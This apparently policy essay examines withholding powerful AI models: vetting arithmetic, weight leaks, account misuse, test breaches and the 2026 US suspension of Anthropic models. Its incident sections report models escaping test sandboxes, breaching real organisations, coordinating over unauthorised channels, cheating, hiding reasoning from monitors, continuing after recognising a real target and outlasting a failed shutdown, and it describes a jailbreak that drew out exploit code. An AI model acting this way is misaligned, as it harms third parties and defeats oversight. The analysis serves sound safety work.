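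OpenAI already does something similar. In May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how a blocked request could produce a message inviting the user to apply for trusted access. Approved Daybreak users get reduced refusals only for requests where these are switched on, so the standard safeguards still cover their other work. The main difference is that OpenAI approves people for a whole tier, while the proposal would require separate proof for each category.

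### The arithmetic of vetting

Malicious applicants are probably rare, so even an accurate check will mostly reject innocent people. Suppose that 100,000 people apply and 10 of them are malicious. The check stops 95 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the others. On average it admits

10 × 0.05 = 0.5

malicious users, or one in every two such rounds. The chance that at least one gets through in a single round is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. The check also turns away

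99,990 × 0.05 ≈ 5,000

legitimate applicants. It is still useful, because it reduces the share of malicious users from 1 in 10,000 applicants to about 1 in 190,000 members. But a rejection is very weak evidence against anyone, since only about 1 in 530 rejected applicants is malicious.

Letting rejected applicants try again admits more legitimate users but also more attackers. If everyone who fails gets one more attempt and the two results are independent, the number of legitimate people turned away falls to about 250, while the average number of malicious users admitted rises to almost one. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. An attacker who applied every week, with a 5 per cent chance each time, would probably get in within about three months unless the company linked the applications. In practice the results are not independent, because a freelancer without the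 right documents or a clumsy forger will fail repeatedly.

The calculation changes much more if attackers can steal a legitimate identity. Suppose that four of the ten do so and pass as often as honest applicants. The check now admits

4 × 0.95 + 6 × 0.05 = 4.1

malicious users on average, about eight times as many as before. Making it stricter barely helps, because the stolen identities belong to people who deserve to pass. If a tougher check stops 99 per cent of the attackers who use their own names but rejects 20 per cent of legitimate identities, it still admits about 3.3 malicious users, and it turns away 20,000 honest ones.

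| Situation | Malicious users admitted, on average | Legitimate applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Original check | 0.5 | 5,000 |
| One more attempt for everyone who fails | 1.0 | 250 |
| Four attackers with stolen identities | 4.1 | 5,000 |
| The same attackers, stricter check | 3.3 | 20,000 |

A live selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but an attacker can avoid the application by taking over an approved account. The original check approves about 95,000 people. If attackers hijack 1 in 10,000 of those accounts in a year, they get nine or ten accounts, 19 times as many as they get by applying.

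Protecting accounts may therefore prevent more misuse than asking applicants further questions. Since September, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a small device without which a stolen password is useless. It accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved internet addresses. Anthropic's two higher tiers also require background checks on users and logins that resist phishing (tricking people into revealing their passwords). But the organisations themselves attest that they meet these conditions, and none of these measures would stop an approved employee from misusing the model.

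### Telling defence from attack

Vetting works best when a person's identity predicts what they will do with the model. A record of finding and reporting security flaws is good evidence of honest intentions, but it cannot rule out that the person will later change their intentions or be bribed. Requiring one also favours people who already have a career in security.

A user's intent is often hard to judge from the request alone. In one of OpenAI's examples from May, the first request was for an exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Defenders need such an exploit to test their repair, but attackers can use it on anyone who has not installed the repair. GPT-5.5 refused an ordinary user but built a self-contained demonstration for a trusted one. When the trusted user asked for the exploit to be tried on a live website, GPT-5.5 refused, but GPT-5.5-Cyber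 agreed.

The important difference between those requests was whose system the user wanted to attack. In cybersecurity, an intrusion is usually a legitimate test if the owner has agreed to it and a crime otherwise, even if the commands are the same. A developer can partly check this by asking for a signed authorisation or having the user place a code on the target website to prove that they control it. In OpenAI's example, the request named a website but did not show who owned it, so the company was relying on its vetting and on the user's promise to stay within the law.

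Checking whether an applicant has permission to test software is less useful when the software is open source, because anyone may study the code. Someone who finds flaws may report them or exploit them, and the developer cannot know which when it decides whether to grant access. It can still monitor what approved users do afterwards. If a user finds many serious flaws and the maintainers never hear about them, the developer has good reason to question that user.

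A user's purpose is even harder to check in biology, because a pathogen has no owner who could authorise a test. Vaccine designers study a virus's surface proteins because the immune system recognises them, and somebody who wanted the virus to escape immunity would study them for the same reason. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards, lists this overlap with medicine as a weakness in how funders try to screen research. It also finds that cloud providers verify customers inconsistently and that no binding rules require users to be verified before they can access models.

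Some biological requests are easier to classify. Very few scientists need help to make a dangerous virus spread more easily, so a developer can refuse such requests from everyone, or from all but a handful of laboratories that it has checked in person, without hindering medicine much. For the much larger number of ambiguous requests, a developer has to depend on the institution's supervision and on later checks by other companies. Firms that make DNA to order, for example, can screen both the sequence and the customer. The review warns that attackers may evade this screening by splitting up their orders or using AI to redesign the sequences, and recommends that the firms compare orders with one another rather than judge each one alone.

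## How withheld models still cause harm

Vetting limits who may use a withheld model, but the model can still cause harm in ways that bypass vetting. Someone may leak or steal the weights, or use an approved account without permission. The model may also attack real systems while the developer is testing it or using it internally, even if the developer shares it with nobody.

### Leaked and stolen weights

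In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that these researchers received the weights and could fine-tune the model for any purpose. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta sent takedown notices over pages that shared the link.

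LLaMA was weak by today's standards, so its leak tells us more about how fast weights spread than about how much damage they can do. A developer could hide a different mark in each recipient's copy, as film studios do with the copies they send to critics. The marks would help the developer trace a leak and might deter some recipients from leaking the model, but they would not undo a leak.

Partners who use a model through an interface have no weights to leak, so an attacker has to steal them from the developer. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* describes a partial test of how hard that might be. Cathedral, a startup that works on cyber operations for the US government, tried to break into Anthropic's systems under an Anthropic programme that pays outsiders to report security flaws. Its staff tried for a few days and failed, but its AI agents then got in within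 12 hours through flaws in business software made by other companies. The agents reached sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic said they did not access source code or model weights and that it shut them out the same day.

The Cathedral breach does not show that anyone could have taken the weights, which a careful company protects much better than its sales records. But the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist. METR's January 2025 essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that a developer can end the risks of public or internal use by stopping that use, but a thief can still take the weights of a model that nobody is running.

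### Misused accounts

Outsiders appear to have gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using the model since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group, which met in a private online chat, gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with information hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

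CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It had found no breach of its own systems or any others beyond the supplier's. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation. The live demonstration makes the claim of unauthorised access credible, but outsiders cannot tell how many people used the model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the breach may also have exposed other unreleased models.

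The group reportedly used Mythos Preview only for simple jobs such as making websites, partly so that Anthropic would not notice. Nobody has linked this use to a cyberattack. But the group chose to limit itself to simple jobs, and Anthropic's controls apparently did not stop it from using the model for two weeks.

David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and said that each additional person made a leak more likely. He also told Fortune that if an online chat group could get access, China already had. That claim goes too far, because one contractor's access is little evidence of what a foreign government has done.

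#### How the risk grows with the number of partners

Suppose that each partner has a 1 per cent chance each year that an attacker compromises one of its accounts, and that the partners' risks are independent. The chance of at least one compromise among *n* partners in a year is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

The risk of a leak is about 39 per cent for 50 partners, roughly the number in Glasswing at its launch, and about 87 per cent for 200, roughly the number after the June expansion. A leak matters most while the developer has a lead over open-weights models, so the table also gives the risk over four months, Epoch AI's estimate of that lead.

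| Partners | At least one compromise in a year | At least one in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 15% |
| 200 | 87% | 49% |
| 650 | 99.9% | 89% |

To keep the yearly risk at 39 per cent while growing from 50 partners to 200, the developer would have to cut each partner's risk from 1 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. It could do this by limiting the number of users at each partner as well as by improving the partners' security. If 200 partners had 25 users each, and each user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking access in a year, the total risk would again be about 39 per cent.

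The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, and the risks are not really independent. If many partners rely on the same login service, one flaw could expose all of them. For the same average risk, this makes a year with no compromise more likely, but in a bad year many more partners could be compromised. The calculation also leaves out suppliers and contractors, through which Mythos Preview was reportedly accessed. A developer should count every organisation whose staff can reach the model, including those it does not consider partners.

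A compromised account does more harm the longer it stays open. If each of 200 partners has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year, the developer should expect two compromises a year. If each lasts two weeks, the minimum length of the Mythos Preview case, attackers get 28 days of use. Cutting the programme to 50 partners would reduce that to seven days. Keeping all 200 partners and closing each compromised account within a day would reduce it to two days, and no defender would lose access. Fast detection helps less against an attacker who needs only one answer from the model.

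### Tests that reach real systems

Testing a dangerous model can cause the harm that the developer is trying to prevent. When evaluators test a model without its safeguards, they often tell it to attack something. If the barrier around the test fails, the most dangerous version of the model may already be carrying out an attack.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in July 2026, several models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face's systems. Hundreds of agents took part, communicating through channels that OpenAI had not authorised. An internal-only research model was mainly responsible. Withholding it from the public had kept OpenAI's customers from using it against Hugging Face, but did not stop the model from breaking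 in during the evaluation.

Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and had told the police, but did not know who was responsible. OpenAI came forward five days later. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm.

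OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, OpenAI had accidentally trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other, and they had been leaving one another messages since May.

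#### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three real organisations over six of those runs. The earliest case dated from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and the company was still trying to reach the third.

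A mistake involving Irregular, the outside company that helped run the tests, had left an internet connection open, so the models reached real systems without breaking out. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they mistook these systems for part of the exercise. Reuters' *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic called this an "operational failure".

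That description of the cause is fair, but two of the models also had reason to doubt the story they had been given, and they responded differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It eventually recognised that the company's systems were probably real, and carried on. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about this but said it needed more tests, which is right, because a single good decision is weak evidence of how the model will act next time. In the remaining case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the site hosting it took it down.

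Muncaster (2026) reported in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that Anthropic had announced a fourth case of unauthorised access on 9 September. *Anthropic、AIモデル「Claude」による4件目の不正アクセスを発表* (2026), a Japanese news report by TECH+, notes that the company's review in July had missed this case. The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is a minimum because it includes only the cases that Anthropic found the first time. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade Research, told Reuters he suspected that other leading AI companies had failed to detect or disclose similar incidents.

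#### Precautions for testers

The two companies' failures call for different precautions. Anthropic wrongly believed that its test machines were cut off from the internet, and somebody could have discovered the mistake by trying to connect before each session. OpenAI did have a barrier in place, but its models were good enough at hacking to get through it. Anyone who tests a model's ability to break into networks has to assume that it will also use that ability on the test network's defences, so the safest arrangement is a set of machines with no physical connection to any outside network.

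Even a short demonstration carries some risk. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, the chance of at least one escape attempt is about 14 per cent in ten runs and 78 per cent in a hundred. Those tests were deliberately harsh, because the model could not complete the task by legitimate means, and most attempts may fail. But a demonstration may also include a task that is too hard for the model if its designers misjudge the difficulty.

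Testers should also use invented names and addresses that match nothing real, because a coincidence of names led Opus 4.7 to its target. They should tell the model to stop if it finds signs that a system is real. This instruction is only a backup, but it is better than assuring the model that nothing it meets is real.

One person needs to be responsible for the connection between the test and the outside world. When two organisations share that responsibility, each may assume the other has closed the connection. After its breaches, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It would be sensible for both partners to take that approach.

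A human also has to be able to stop the test. On 20 September, according to Tom's Hardware, an OpenAI research model in training bypassed its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and somebody acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. Testers should therefore test the shutdown by triggering it before they start.

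Finally, testers need to decide in advance whom they will tell if something escapes, and how quickly. Anthropic found its first three breaches on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. OpenAI took 84 days to tell Services Australia, a government agency, that OpenAI's agents had got into a health statistics portal and opened non-public files. An agency cannot repair the flaw or check what else happened until it knows about the breach.

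### The developer's own use

Most safety rules focus on a product's release. METR argues in its essay that this suits products such as cars and toys, where the main danger is to the customer, but not powerful AI, which can endanger people who never use it. Thieves may steal the model's weights. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, perhaps without anyone outside the company knowing. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to another computer. A test before release comes too late to prevent these harms if staff have already been using the model for months.

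The events of 2026 strongly support METR's third concern. The Hugging Face attack and the September shutdown failure both involved internal research models and happened during tests or training, before any decision to release. None of the incidents described here involved employees deliberately misusing a model, so that risk remains more speculative, though it would also be the easiest for a company to hide.

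METR wanted developers to keep testing models before release, but also to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before staff start using a model widely. It asked them to avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle, to secure the weights before training anything more powerful, and to monitor internal use. OpenAI's current review before a model moves from research to internal use follows the recommendation to test earlier. But that review alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. A model can do damage while the company is still evaluating it, so controls on training and testing have to be in place first.

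The number of known incidents is better evidence that such incidents are common than that they are severe. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in worrying ways. That total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the cases are not known to have caused any harm. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests, so even a low failure rate produces a large count.

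#### Staff who oppose release

Some employees have concluded that certain models should never be released. On 24 November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

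The sources worried most about supervision. Researchers have relied on models writing out their reasoning, which lets a monitor catch a bad plan before the model acts on it. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Reinforcement learning may make this worse because it rewards a high score even if the model cheated to get it.

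The sources were anonymous, and Mills does not say how many employees share their view or which tests they had seen. More than two dozen people are enough to show that the debate is real, but not how dangerous any particular model is. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

In its reply, Anthropic pointed to the weakness in the proposal: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility began in training, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Withholding a model is a sensible response to the fear that customers will misuse it. But the developer's own staff still have the model, and they may let it write code and run experiments for the next one. People who fear that a model deceives its supervisors should therefore want limits on internal use and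 training at least as much as a ban on release.

### Secrecy and concentration

Even a company that keeps its models perfectly secure could cause harm by keeping them secret. METR gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which can produce realistic pictures of almost anything. People who do not know that such tools exist have less reason to doubt a shocking photograph, so they are easier to fool.

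Secrecy about accidents is harder to defend. Anthropic started its review because OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack, and the review found breaches that two of the victims had missed. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might have left the connection open. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) reports that most results from the tests behind the September count are not public. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, US Representative Greg Casar said after the November report that the public deserved to hear directly from the worried employees. METR had asked for much stronger whistleblower protection nearly two years earlier.

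Withholding models also concentrates their benefits. Mills describes one idea in which the most capable models would stay inside the leading companies, which would sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. Attackers would have fewer accounts to steal. But a few executives would decide which industries got help, while their own staff would have the strongest tools for hacking and research. Customers could judge a product's answers but could not examine the model behind it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers also see risks in internal testing and use.

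Deciding how many partners should have access to a withheld model is difficult because each partner the developer removes makes a leak less likely but leaves power in fewer hands. No calculation can settle how much of one risk to accept to reduce the other, partly because a leak is a sudden event that everyone would eventually notice, whereas a company's advantage may grow without any single event that causes alarm.

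Developers have less excuse for hiding what a model can do than for withholding the model itself, because they can publish its capabilities without giving anyone access. METR accepts that secrecy about a model's existence or abilities provides some security, and compares disclosure with the reporting of software flaws, where a delay is often reasonable. But that secrecy can end early, as it did when Fortune revealed Mythos's existence before Anthropic had announced the model. Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

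## Who decides who gets access

A developer normally decides who may use its model, because the model runs on the developer's servers. For about four weeks in June and July 2026, the US government took over much of that decision. It barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, chose which organisations could regain access to one of them, and had OpenAI limit a new model to a short list of customers.

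### Company, government or independent body

Toh and Jain compare three arrangements. Developers can classify their own models, which is quick but involves no independent check. Regulators can write thresholds into law, which carries authority but is slow and treats very different models alike. Toh and Jain prefer the third, in which an independent body certifies each model, though whoever decides has interests of their own.

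| Who decides | What they know | What they can enforce | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model, its safeguards and how customers use it | Closing any account on its own servers, but none on a rival's | Sales, publicity and grateful partners |
| A government | Secret intelligence about attackers, but little about the model unless the developer provides access | A legal ban within its own jurisdiction | National security, political credit, an advantage for domestic firms |
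| An independent body | The results of whatever tests the developer permits | Nothing, unless a law or contract gives its verdict force | Fees, influence and future access |

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four qualities a government body needs if developers are to share sensitive safety information with it: the ability to keep secrets, technical understanding, enough staff and legal authority to respond, and impartiality. They warn that governments will need a lot of time and talent to develop all four. A body that controls access needs the same qualities, because a bad decision can cut off customers within hours.

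### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary process. Less than two weeks earlier, Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

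1. Agencies create a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities.
2. A developer asks the government to assess a model that it is still developing.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
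5. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order puts the 30-day review before even selected partners receive the model, although news reports described it as a review before public release. A developer that used all 30 days would therefore delay defenders too. If open-weights models are four months behind, as Epoch AI estimated, the delay would use up about a quarter of the defenders' head start.

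Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train their models to pass, and gives attackers no hints. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold, and agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

The order says that nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the process. The government intervened twice before that deadline, both times much more forcefully than the order described.

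### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government directed the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

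Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the letter as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer. The researchers had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic said the method it had heard about was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

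#### The administration's reasons

Officials said that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department also assessed the risk of diversion, the export-control term for a product reaching people the government did not approve. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

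David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, put some of the blame on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Sacks said Amodei had come to Washington in April and more or less announced that he had created a cyber weapon. Sacks thought there was "some truth" to the alarm (Associated Press, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Los Angeles Times).

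#### The evidence

The technical case for the suspension was weak. Anthropic repeated the Amazon tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The jailbreak therefore added almost no risk.

Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University and former Facebook security chief, said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, also posed. Stamos cannot speak for the whole industry. Anthropic had a product to defend, but anyone with Amazon's prompts could easily expose a false comparison by running them on the same public models.

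A better argument for a short halt is that officials could not know what the jailbreak might lead to. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a minor bypass might have led to a serious one. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. But this argument does not explain why the ban was based on nationality. Under the directive, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, while a German engineer at an American hospital could not.

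Anthropic complied but objected that no company's safeguards are perfect. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, nobody could release a new one. It still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

#### The return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to organisations on a list attached to his letter, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This order makes sense if the main danger is who uses the model, because Mythos 5 had few users and Anthropic knew who they were.

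Four days later the government withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, security improved very little, while customers lost the model for almost three weeks and got back one that interrupted harmless work more often.

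### GPT-5.6 Sol's approved customers

OpenAI was able to negotiate before its launch. Sam Altman, its chief executive, spoke to Lutnick on 24 June, and two days later the company began previewing GPT-5.6 Sol with about 20 customers.

Accounts differ on who chose the partners for OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 Sol preview. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Associated Press says that the administration approved them. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they were approved customer by customer. OpenAI had a reason to play down how much control it had given up, so the government probably had at least a veto.

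OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the process because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks. It also argued that Sol was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a full working attack by itself.

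CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The general launch followed around 9 July, after the government approved it.

OpenAI's customers fared better than Anthropic's had. They lost nothing they were already using, and specialists examined the model before the government decided. The delay lasted about two weeks, and OpenAI could use that time to find out whether its safeguards hindered legitimate work. But OpenAI did not name the 20 customers when the preview began, so outsiders could not judge whether they were the right ones. Officials who approve customers one at a time also could not handle a programme like OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which was meant to serve thousands of people.

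### The rules since July

The federal process remains formally voluntary, but developers have a strong reason to take part. The June directive did not depend on the executive order, and the government kept the power to impose new controls when it withdrew those ones. A developer that declines to take part might therefore face new controls.

When the controls ended, Anthropic committed to giving government testers early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working on a common industry standard. The government also helps review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access tier.

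Anthropic is also drafting a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It covers how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of use, since it needed only a simple request. With the scale, officials would know what to measure before they suspended a model, though they and Anthropic could still disagree about the scores.

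### Who was left out

Large technology companies got access to the Mythos models before almost anyone else. The fixes they release protect everyone who installs them, but don't protect a small company's own software or a water utility's badly configured network.

The executive order dealt with part of this problem. It directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to issue guidance that would help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to divide up scanning for flaws, confirm the results and coordinate fixes. The clearinghouse may help a rural hospital more than access to a model would, because a hospital without security staff can install a fix but can't do much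 with a long list of possible flaws.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, uses the term "differential access" for arrangements that deliberately favour defenders. IAPS's *Scaling Securely* lists three versions: Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. Even under Deny by Default, the most restrictive, developers should try to give cyber defenders an advantage. The June directive instead took Mythos 5 away from defenders Anthropic had already vetted.

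Foreign defenders had to wait longest to regain access. On 30 June, when Fable 5 was about to return worldwide, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still asking the government to let it restore access for other partners, including international ones. The directive's wording would also have barred British staff at the UK's AISI from using Fable 5, although AISI had helped to test the model's safeguards before its launch.

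Open-source maintainers fit badly into any national list of organisations because many are unpaid volunteers and they live all over the world. If a maintainer in Brazil looks after a program that American banks use, it makes little sense to let the banks search it for flaws with the model but deny the model to the person who has to repair them. The model's developer could approve maintainers by project, since public records show who maintains a program. It could then let them use the model only on that program's code.

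### Reporting a capability to a coordinator

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the maintainer privately and publishes the details only after the maintainer has had time to fix it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts to adapt this practice to AI, where the sensitive information is that a model can do something dangerous.

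1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be the developer, an outside evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder reports it to the developer and to a coordinator, ideally a government office, with legal protection for the report.
3. The coordinator sorts the reports and sends the serious ones to the agency responsible for that type of threat.
4. The agency verifies the evidence and brings in other experts if it needs them.
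5. The developer tightens security around the model and may delay its release.
6. Defenders prepare before the public hears of the capability, sometimes with the help of the model itself.

In the paper's example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and agencies work with the developer to find and repair the flaws. A year later, a hostile country trains an equally good model and attacks, with minimal effect.

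The scheme gains time only while attackers do not know about the capability or cannot get a model that has it. A full year now looks optimistic, because open-weights models follow closely behind the best closed ones.

Secrecy would have achieved little in June 2026, because Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April. Verifying Amazon's report would have been much more useful. A coordinator that received the report could have asked CAISI to try the same prompts on older models before anyone sent a directive. If CAISI's results had matched Anthropic's, the government would have had little reason to suspend Fable 5.

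In *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee recommend the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, as the coordinating office. The June events are a good argument against that choice. If a report can lead the same office to ban a model, developers have a reason to keep quiet about their own models and to report their rivals'. O'Brien and colleagues had already found that finders of all kinds have reasons not to tell the government what they know. A separate office with no power to ban anything would probably receive more information.

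The coordinator would also need a clear definition of what companies should report. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. When the definition is vague, a company may report nothing because it doubts its legal protection, or may overwhelm the coordinator by reporting everything because it fears punishment for not reporting.

Kolt and colleagues would also share some of the information with other developers, but only those that contribute reports themselves. These developers would learn about risks and safeguards, while only governments would receive details of training and design. In June, this arrangement could have let Anthropic's competitors immediately check their own models for the same bypass.

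The scheme would be harder to run for biology than for cybersecurity. Cyber defenders have shared warnings for years, but government and industry have no established way to share information about biological capabilities, according to War on the Rocks. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the memo by Kraprayoon and colleagues, says that no agency has clear responsibility for responding to particular kinds of AI threat. A coordinator who received an alarming report about a pathogen might therefore not know whom to contact.

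### Access tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain want regulators to decide which groups of people may use which kinds of model, and divide models into three tiers.

| Tier | Intended use | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI for Learning | Education and training | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2. AI for Exploration | Research, development and business | Registered users, with stricter checks for more capable models | Open or restricted |
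| 3. Full-Scale Frontier AI | The most capable and consequential work | Vetted organisations, with records of their use | Not available for download |

An assessor rates each model on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes in the field where people will use it, and its declared purpose. For capability, tests of dangerous abilities count for more than ordinary benchmarks or the amount of computing used in training. Autonomy runs from 0, for a model that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or create other agents. The model's tier is the highest that any of the four ratings indicates:

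*T* = max(*T*<sub>capability</sub>, *T*<sub>autonomy</sub>, *T*<sub>field</sub>, *T*<sub>purpose</sub>)

A homework assistant that could also write advanced exploits would therefore be in Tier 3, even though its purpose is harmless. Evidence of safety can loosen the conditions within a tier but cannot move a model to a lower tier. If that evidence is missing, or someone shows that the safeguards can be removed, the assessor can provisionally move the model to a higher tier.

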